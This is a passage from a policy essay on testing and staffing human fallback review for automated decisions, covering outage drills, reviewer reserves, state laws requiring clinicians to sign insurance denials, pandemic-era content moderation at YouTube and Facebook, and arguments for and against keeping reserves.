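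Hospitals get some of their practice with fallback systems from planned shutdowns. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that switched off its main system from 2 to 3.30 one morning for an upgrade. Staff had advance notice and a separate emergency system for prescriptions. They issued 22 prescriptions, including orders for laboratory tests, and took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete each one. The exercise added little disruption because the system had to go down anyway, but 22 prescriptions in the middle of the night are weak evidence of how the fallback would perform on a busy morning.

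King's College Hospital in London had a harder test when its intensive care unit lost its records system for eight hours without warning. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff managed to switch to paper. They had a version of the patient charts that did not depend on the main server, and could print it from designated computers if the whole network failed. But the network was failing only in places and there was no hospital-wide plan, so staff took longer to work out what had gone wrong.

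### Who takes part, and how to protect applicants

Everyone the plan relies on should take part in the test, including borrowed staff, the officials who sign decisions, the IT and phone teams, and the vendor. The European Central Bank made a live trial of its backup payment system mandatory for critical participants, according to its *Regular reporting on operational matters* (2025). A claimants' organisation could help set the longest tolerable wait.

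Someone from outside the unit should run and mark the test. After the Bank of England's system for large payments failed, Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015) found that the board overseeing the system consisted of the same staff who ran it. Weak testing had also missed the faults that caused the failure.

A drill must not delay or harm real applicants. The safest method is to use copies of closed cases. If the agency wants to test current cases, applicants should get their normal decision at the usual time while staff decide a copy. If staff find that the AI wrongly refused someone, the agency should correct the decision at once. If staff would have refused someone the AI approved, that person should not lose the benefit because of the drill alone. An experienced official should examine the evidence first, and the person should have the usual notice and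 right of appeal. The assessor should remove names where possible and stop the drill if the queue of real cases passes a limit agreed beforehand.

### A sample result for the agency

The agency plans to borrow 19 people to help its 50 caseworkers through the four-week wave. For the live run, five caseworkers and five of the borrowed staff spend a week on the test queue. This takes 175 hours of caseworkers' time, which is as much as the team can normally spare in a week. Each of the 19 borrowed staff also signs one test decision, to check that the computer system lets them.

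| Measure | Pass mark | On paper | First live run | Second live run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to decide and sign | – | 69 | 64 | 71 |
| Minutes per requested case | – | 52.5 | 60 | 55 |
| Requests the whole team could complete per week | 1,151 | 1,160 | 840 | 1,184 |
| Wait for the last person in the wave | 45 days | 44 days | 72 days | 43 days |
| Correct decisions in a blind check of 100 | 85 | Not tested | 87 | 88 |
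| Planted errors reversed, out of 50 | 40 | Not tested | 33 | 43 |
| Result | – | Pass on deadline | Fail | Pass |

In the first live run, five of the borrowed staff could not sign decisions because nobody had given them access. The manual form predated the last rule change, so reviewers kept stopping to ask colleagues about it. They also missed 17 planted errors, mostly in files without a payslip. The agency gave the five people access, rewrote the form, told reviewers to ask for missing payslips, and found two more people to borrow. It then repeated the test with different cases.

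Even in the first run, the agency could easily have handled the normal rate of 200 requests a week. In a four-week wave, it could have met the deadline if up to about 11 per cent of people had refused. It only narrowly passed the second run. If one of the 71 reviewers had been ill throughout the wave and its aftermath, the last person would have waited slightly more than 45 days. The agency should report that weakness along with the pass.

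### How manual working performed in two outages

In October 2021 ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel. Full recovery took eight weeks. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) compared the hospital's average weekly activity after the attack with that in the same period of 2019.

| Weekly average | 2019 | 2021, after the attack |
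|---|---|---|
| Surgical operations | 243 | 143 |
| Emergency department visits | 2,480 | 2,084 |
| Births | 86 | 79 |
| Heart catheterisations | 27 | 28 |

The differences in births and heart catheterisations were not statistically significant. Staff labelled blood samples by hand, phoned results to the wards and photographed scans with their smartphones. But the hospital protected its urgent work largely by postponing elective procedures and sending some ambulance patients elsewhere. A benefits agency can postpone other work too, but it cannot send claimants to another agency.

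An agency that counts only completed cases in a drill could miss errors in how staff handled them. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites research on American ransomware attacks which found that deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent while systems were down. In another study, laboratory staff reported more specimens with the wrong name or case number.

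The Bank of England's 2014 outage lasted about nine hours. Staff used manual arrangements agreed in advance to complete the most urgent payments, those into an international currency settlement system, but missed the deadlines for two Asian markets by about an hour and a half. They had no prepared scripts for checking and repairing the accounts, which prolonged the outage. All 142,759 payments due that day through CHAPS, the main sterling payment scheme, still went through, because the Bank extended its hours and the computer system settled most of them once it was working again. Staff had to process only a small, urgent share of the day's payments manually.

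The Bank also had a backup computer system but decided not to switch to it, according to Finextra's *BofE rapped over crisis management failings in RTGS breakdown*. A drill should therefore test whether managers would start the fallback and who would make that decision. The Bank's main system had been available without interruption for five years, so staff had had little occasion to practise.

Repairs can take years. After outages in 2020, the central banks that run the euro area's main payment system drew up 155 remedial actions, and one was still unfinished in July 2025, according to BTW Media. Software updates can also introduce faults. The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026) reports that a single update caused both outages that summer. A deployer should therefore test its fallback on a regular schedule and again after any major change to the system.

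### The proposal to prove 72 hours without AI

A 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site associated with the effective altruism movement, proposes that institutions prove they could run for 72 hours without AI. It describes a fallback as real when there are stated conditions for switching the AI off, staff know who can do it, they have practised the manual procedure, and managers have watched them keep the operation safe. It calls a fallback fake if it exists only in slides and risk registers, on the assumption that staff will "just switch to manual".

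The post is about AI failure in chemical plants, where AI mostly advises operators or adjusts settings, and separate safety systems can shut equipment down without it. It describes a drill that is plausible but, as the author makes clear, hypothetical. Operators lose the AI that has helped run a distillation column for three years. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but need considerably longer, and a junior operator realises that they have never run it without the AI.

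The distinction between real and fake fallback also applies to an office where some of the listed reviewers cannot decide a case alone. Two of the post's suggested measures would be useful there: the error rate without AI and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill.

*Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes having a plan for switching off a deployed AI system quickly without seriously damaging the work it does. Like the 72-hour test, this would prepare an organisation for losing its AI, which is a different problem from people declining to use it.

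### Why surviving an outage is not enough

A collective opt-out leaves some people waiting for staff, perhaps for months, while the AI keeps running for others. An outage takes the AI away from everyone, but only for a short time.

If the agency's software fails for three working days, at 4,000 decisions a day, 12,000 cases go undecided, the same number as in the four-week opt-out wave. The software can clear the outage backlog as soon as it restarts, and few claimants would have to wait much longer than three days, even if the caseworkers did nothing. But the software cannot decide any of the opt-out cases. With only the agency's 50 caseworkers to decide them, the last of those people would wait 182 days.

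Staff also face different difficulties in an outage than in a mass opt-out. In an outage, they may lose the case files along with the AI, but managers can declare an emergency and suspend other work. During an opt-out, staff can still open the files, but the software also keeps referring 1,600 exceptions a week. Reviewers have to alternate between cases with a score and cases without one, which may be harder than working without scores all day. People who accept the AI get their answers immediately, which puts pressure on those in the queue to accept it too.

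A 72-hour outage drill is good at exposing missing forms, passwords and procedures, but it is too short to show whether reviewers become less accurate in the fifth week, how many people withdraw, or whether other departments will demand their staff back. A week-long live test cannot show these things either, so the agency should keep measuring accuracy and withdrawals during any real surge.

### Costs, drills for show and publication

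The agency's live run takes 350 hours of reviewers' time. Blind checks of 100 cases by two experienced reviewers, at an hour per check, add 200 hours, and preparation might take another 50. The total is 600 hours, about 0.7 per cent of the hours 50 caseworkers work in a year. It is hard to find good evidence on how much such a drill improves performance in a real surge, so a small firm should probably spend less time on it. It could do the paper test and have a manager decide five old cases without the software.

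An organisation can also pass a drill by preparing only for the drill. When the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models and scenarios for comment, Barr (2025), one of its governors, argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would make temporary changes to look safer and pay less attention to risks outside the official test. An agency could do much the same by cancelling leave and bringing back retired caseworkers for the test week. To prevent this, the assessor should choose the week at short notice, take staff from the ordinary rota and change the scenario each time.

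Openness about the method may also help. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* summarises the argument that public comment makes the Fed's stress test fairer and its models more reliable. A deployer can get most of this benefit by publishing its pass marks and general method while keeping the date, case files and planted errors secret.

A test is also partly for show if nothing depends on the result. The Federal Reserve decided not to use its 2026 stress test results to update banks' capital requirements while it considered public comments. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) because the decision left the requirements at outdated levels. A deployer should decide in advance what a failed test will trigger, such as a halt to further staff cuts until the deployer passes.

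The Federal Reserve publishes each bank's stress-test results, and deployers should publish theirs. Applicants could then see how long an opt-out might delay them, and regulators could compare agencies. The best argument against publication is that it could provoke the surge the agency fears, because campaigners who knew the agency would fail above 11 per cent could work out how many requests to organise. News of a bank's weakness can similarly start a run. According to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), a government backstop played a big role in the success of the first bank stress test, in 2009. An agency that has not yet arranged extra staff has no equivalent protection. It could reasonably give the result to its regulator at once and publish it three months later, whether or not it has finished the repairs.

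## Keeping reviewers in reserve and rationing them in a surge

An organisation that fails its test can pay for more reviewers before a surge, or decide during the surge whose cases to review first. Keeping reviewers in reserve costs money every year, even when there is no surge. Rationing avoids that expense, but people wait longer for a review when a surge comes.

### Arranging a reserve

A regulator could require deployers to keep a minimum coverage ratio, much as bank regulators require a minimum of easily sold assets. None of the laws compared earlier sets such a minimum. The invented benefits agency has a ratio of 2 per cent and would need about 5.8 per cent to answer its four-week wave on time, which means 19 more reviewers. At £40,000 each, they would cost taxpayers £760,000 a year. The agency could evade the rule by listing staff who cannot decide a case alone, by assuming ten-minute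 reviews, or by reclassifying automated decisions as "decision support" so that they drop out of the calculation. The regulator should therefore calculate the ratio from the capacity the agency achieved in a live test.

Rotating staff through unaided work keeps existing reviewers able to decide cases without the AI, though it adds no new ones, and it can take almost no extra time. If the agency shares its 200 ordinary weekly requests among all 50 caseworkers, instead of giving them to a small specialist team, each caseworker decides four cases a week without the AI. Giving each caseworker two more, taken from those the software would normally decide, would use 87.5 hours a week, a quarter of the team's spare time. Staff get no practice if they look up the AI's score first, so the system should hide it until they have recorded a decision. In 2013 the US aviation regulator similarly encouraged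 airlines to have their pilots practise flying by hand, because constant use of the autopilot can weaken their skills.

Ten agencies could share one reserve of 19 reviewers for £76,000 a year each. American states already lend one another emergency staff under a compact, and the state that asks for help pays for it. But a shared reserve is too small if several members have a surge at once, which is likely if they all bought the same software. Each member could also count the same 19 people towards its own minimum. Sharing works best where everyone uses the same standards, as in medicine. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), independent review organisations hear patients' disputes with health insurers. Their medical reviewers can override any insurer's standards they find unreasonable, and the insurer pays the charges.

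A large enough charge for late review gives a deployer a reason to employ enough reviewers. Without extra staff, the agency answers about 16,900 people late in its wave. If such a wave has a 10 per cent chance each year, the average is 1,690 late answers a year. Employing 19 permanent reviewers then saves money only if each late answer costs the agency more than about £450. Managers can avoid the charge by rushing reviews, or by declaring requests incomplete so that the clock does not start. A public agency also pays with taxpayers' money, which weakens the incentive. A fixed sum paid automatically to the person waiting would at least avoid the paperwork that penalty claims created in the Dutch recovery operation.

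The strictest option is to let an organisation automate only as many decisions as its reviewers could support. If review capacity had to be at least 5.8 per cent of automated decisions, the agency's 400 spare reviews a week would support about 6,900 automated decisions. People would have to make the other 13,100, which would take nearly 330 more caseworkers, and applicants would wait longer while the agency hired them. Letting software approve claims but requiring a person to make every refusal would take far fewer caseworkers, since the agency's 2,000 weekly refusals would occupy 50. Several American states have adopted a similar rule for health insurance.

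### Laws that leave refusals to people

Since 11 June 2026, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may refuse prior authorisation in Washington state on the ground that a treatment is not medically necessary. Software may still approve requests. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Tina Orwall, the state senator who sponsored the law, argued that only physicians should deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm", according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). But doctors signed Cigna's denials in batches, so the oath alone is not much of a safeguard.

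Under the rule, the number of requests an insurer can refuse depends on how many clinicians it has. Suppose an insurer wants to refuse 1,000 requests in a week, but its seven clinicians can complete only 490 half-hour reviews. It has to approve the other 510, decide them late, or review faster. Washington requires insurers to decide standard electronic requests within three days and urgent ones within a day, which makes delay difficult, so an insurer short of clinicians will be tempted to approve more treatment or speed up its reviews.

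Larger insurers must report each year what percentage of their denials AI aided, what percentage of decisions were late, and how many hours a decision took on average. A regulator could see from this how often decisions were late but not whether reviewers rushed them, because the report does not have to include the number of reviewers or the time they spent on each denial. The state's insurance commissioner may ask these insurers for more information, so the commissioner could probably obtain both figures without a new law. The insurers have to pay for both the clinicians and the independent reviewers.

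Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists similar laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Utah, and one in Illinois about insurers that replace a doctor's billing code with a cheaper one. These laws differ mainly in who must review and what the insurer must disclose. According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Iowa insurers must attest to the reviewer's qualifications, and Utah requires "independent medical judgment" and disclosure of AI use to the state. Georgia requires a clinician to take part but does not explicitly require that patients or providers be told about the AI. Neither summary mentions a minimum number of reviewers or a minimum time per case.

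Many patients also fall outside state laws. Monahan (2026) points out in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, broadly overrides state law and offers limited remedies. Illinois expressly excludes plans that employers fund themselves.

Human-review laws are appearing in other sectors too. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) describes laws ranging from a Virginia one that requires only some "human involvement" in criminal justice decisions to a Texas one that bans algorithms from denying health benefits. Khan warns that under the weaker laws, organisations can use even a cursory review to avoid the law's restrictions. The provision most relevant to surges, from an earlier version of a California bill on critical infrastructure, would have prohibited performance measures that might pressure workers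 into accepting an AI's recommendation. A target for cases closed per hour could easily be such a measure.

### When YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to ration human review at short notice. Their shortage came from losing reviewers, whereas in a collective opt-out it comes from getting more requests with the same number of reviewers.

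Facebook promised to keep paying the contract reviewers it sent home, according to Reuters' *Facebook to send content review contract workers home amid virus concerns* (2020). It therefore retained the reviewers but could not use many of them, because they could not safely review graphic material at home. The company moved review of its most sensitive categories, such as suicide and child exploitation, to full-time employees (Michigan Public's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators* (2020)).

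YouTube chose to let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. It could instead have limited removals to the number of videos its remaining reviewers could check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that this would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. The table gives the two companies' figures for the first three quarters of 2020, some of them as reported by MyJoyOnline, Tubefilter (2020) and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020).

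| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | – |
| YouTube: removals appealed | 165,941 | 325,439 | – |
| YouTube: share of appeals that succeeded | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | – |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 | – |
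| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: action on child nudity and exploitation | About 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |

Appeals to YouTube doubled because there were so many more removals, while the share of removals that people appealed stayed close to 3 per cent. (TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* puts first-quarter removals at 5.6 million, which hardly changes the result.) YouTube restored about 163,000 videos on appeal, roughly four times as many as in the previous quarter. It could do this because it had expected more appeals and assigned extra staff to them. If people had appealed 15 per cent of removals, YouTube would have had 1.7 million appeals to review.

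YouTube also reduced the harm a wrong removal could do. Strikes can eventually lead to someone losing their channel. When software removed a video without human review, YouTube did not issue a strike unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. A benefits agency could similarly suspend penalties and debt collection until a person has looked at the case.

Facebook almost stopped hearing appeals. Users could still record that they disagreed with a decision, but the company warned that it "likely won't review content a second time". Its vice president Guy Rosen told reporters that staff studied the disagreements in aggregate and restored content where they found a problem (*Press Call Transcript*, 2020). Gizmodo noted that in the second quarter Facebook restored, without an appeal, 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate. Studying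 disagreements in aggregate could correct a mistake that affected thousands of posts, but it was unlikely to help someone whose post the software had misclassified for an unusual reason.

The shortage of reviewers affected some kinds of content much more than others. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) attributes the falls in action on self-injury and child exploitation to this shortage, because the company relied heavily on people in those areas. Action on hate speech more than doubled, mainly because the detection software had improved. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) states that the Instagram figures had recovered by the third quarter, although review capacity was still below normal. These figures count what the company acted on, so they do not show how much harmful material it missed.

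By September 2020, Tubefilter reported, YouTube was bringing back more human moderators after its machines had proved to be what a Financial Times article called "overzealous censors" (quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI*, 2020). Facebook regained some manual review capacity that month, but its appeals process took longer to recover. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), the company excluded users' recorded disagreements from its appeal figures until the second quarter of 2022, when it was again reviewing many of them.

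### Rationing reviews during a surge

Facebook also used AI to rank content by severity, so reviewers saw the most dangerous posts first. Ranking by urgency can help a few people a lot while delaying the rest only slightly. Suppose a tenth of the people in the agency's four-week wave have no money for food or rent. If reviewers take their cases first, they wait less than a week instead of up to 182 days, and the last of the other people waits about 192 days. The benefit disappears if too many people count as urgent. If 40 per cent do, 1,200 urgent requests arrive each week and reviewers can complete only 400.

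Someone who declined AI would probably accept the ranking if it followed a published rule, but she would have good reason to object if an AI did the ranking. Washington's health insurance law treats a request as urgent if a provider who knows the patient's condition believes that delay would leave her in severe pain. An agency could similarly treat a case as urgent if a doctor or a housing adviser says it is.

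Continuing to pay a benefit until a person has reviewed the case makes the agency bear the cost of its own delay. Washington insurers must, if asked, keep covering care a patient is already receiving when she requests independent review, but she may have to pay for that care if she loses. Suppose every request in the agency's wave concerned a benefit of £100 a week that the agency wanted to stop. Payments during the backlog would total about £29 million, compared with about £4 million if the agency had 19 extra reviewers from the start. Some of that money would go to people who were entitled to it anyway. Most people who declined AI would welcome the arrangement, although the risk of having to repay months of benefit might frighten some into withdrawing their requests. Continued payment wouldn't help new applicants unless the agency also made provisional payments.

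The agency could pause work that it starts itself, such as routine reassessments and fraud checks, as Florida did when it suspended terminations of Medicaid coverage. This would stop the software from creating new disputes and free the staff who handle the resulting cases. The agency would overpay some people for longer, but people who declined AI would lose nothing from the pause. The agency could not pause its software completely, because its caseworkers could make only a tenth of the decisions.

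If many requests raise the same issue, the agency can decide it once and apply the answer to everyone, as Australia did when it refunded the Robodebt debts in bulk. The agency could repay the 52,000 people harmed by a single faulty rule within weeks, instead of reviewing their cases for years, if it accepted that some would get money they were not owed. It should use this method only to grant claims, because a refusal may depend on facts that differ from person to person. Bulk repayment would satisfy people who wanted the money but not those who wanted an official to listen to them. Most Dutch parents chose the slower route, where they could tell their story.

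AI could also prepare the files for human reviewers, except where the law forbids it, as Colorado's new rules reportedly do. This makes the reviewer less independent, because an AI summary may omit the one document that matters. A claimant who only wants a wrong income figure corrected would probably accept this, while one who objects to AI on principle would not, so the agency can ask about it on the request form. But if an AI-prepared review takes six weeks and an unaided one takes six months, claimants without savings have little choice but to accept the AI-prepared one.

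### The case against building reserves

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that lawmakers have the default backwards. Where AI outperforms people, the law should give individuals a right to demand it and organisations a duty to use it, and should sometimes prohibit human intervention. Lobel, a law professor, objects that lawmakers count an AI's failures without comparing them with the failures of the people it would replace. She proposes comparing the two on six points:

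- performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how many people each can serve
- how far each can explain its decisions
- how easily others can detect and trace its failures
- its prospects for improvement
- who is liable for mistakes

Lobel thinks lawmakers avoid this comparison partly because people prefer what they already have and overestimate their own judgement. She cites experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human decide, and suggests that laws requiring a final human decision-maker encourage fear of automated decisions. Her best example is aviation, where international rules let aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Passengers accept that the autopilot has control where the risk is greatest.

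The argument becomes stronger as software improves, and two further points that Lobel does not make also support it. One is that reviewers who wait for a surge cost money that could improve the system for everyone. Suppose the agency's software wrongly refuses 200 people a week, or 10,400 a year. If spending £760,000 a year on better software and data prevented a tenth of those errors, 1,040 more people would get the right answer every year, including people who would never have complained. Spending the same money on 19 reviewers would prevent an average of 1,690 late answers a year, but many of the people spared a delay would get the same decision anyway. On these figures, the money does more good if it is spent on software.

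People who decline AI can also delay people who do not. If the agency's reviewers divided their time evenly among all the cases that arrived during the wave, about 3,600 routine exceptions from claimants who had not declined AI would still be waiting after four weeks.

These are good reasons not to employ a permanent team with nothing to do, but much weaker reasons to reject a tested plan for borrowing staff who do other useful work in years without a surge. Better software does not replace a reserve, because the agency will need reviewers most when the software has failed in a way nobody foresaw. Lobel's comparison also concerns performance across all cases, whereas people who ask for review are more likely than average to have been wrongly refused. Her aviation example partly supports keeping people in practice, since pilots still have to train.

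The agency can protect people who accepted the AI from delay by completing the routine exceptions first, but then everyone who declined waits longer. That seems fair to someone who declined on principle, as long as the agency told her how long she might wait, but it is unfair to someone asking the agency to correct its own mistake. The agency should therefore ask people why they want a review, and put those reporting a mistake ahead of those with a general objection.

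### What needs a person, and what needs a better remedy

The right to refuse gives people bargaining power because refusals burden the organisation. A large reserve reduces that power, since an agency that can easily handle many refusals at once has less reason to change the system people are objecting to. Continued payments and automatic compensation for delay put pressure on the organisation without requiring any reviewers. Khan reports that unions, however, see human-review laws as protection against job losses, and only human posts would satisfy them.

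A claimant who objects to AI processing on grounds of dignity usually needs a human reviewer. She may know that the software is more accurate and still want someone to listen to her and answer her objections. Lobel treats this preference as irrational, but that is true only if accuracy is all she wants, and the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment evidently wanted more. Such a claimant needs a reviewer who has time for her, so she may prefer a full review in three months to a cursory one this week.

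A clerk can often correct an error by replacing a wrong figure, unless someone disputes the facts or the software was not built to consider the person's circumstances. If 70 per cent of the requests in the agency's wave were simple corrections that clerks could make, only 900 a week would need a full review. Reviewers would have to complete about 345 a week to meet the 45-day deadline, and the agency's existing 50 caseworkers can complete 400.
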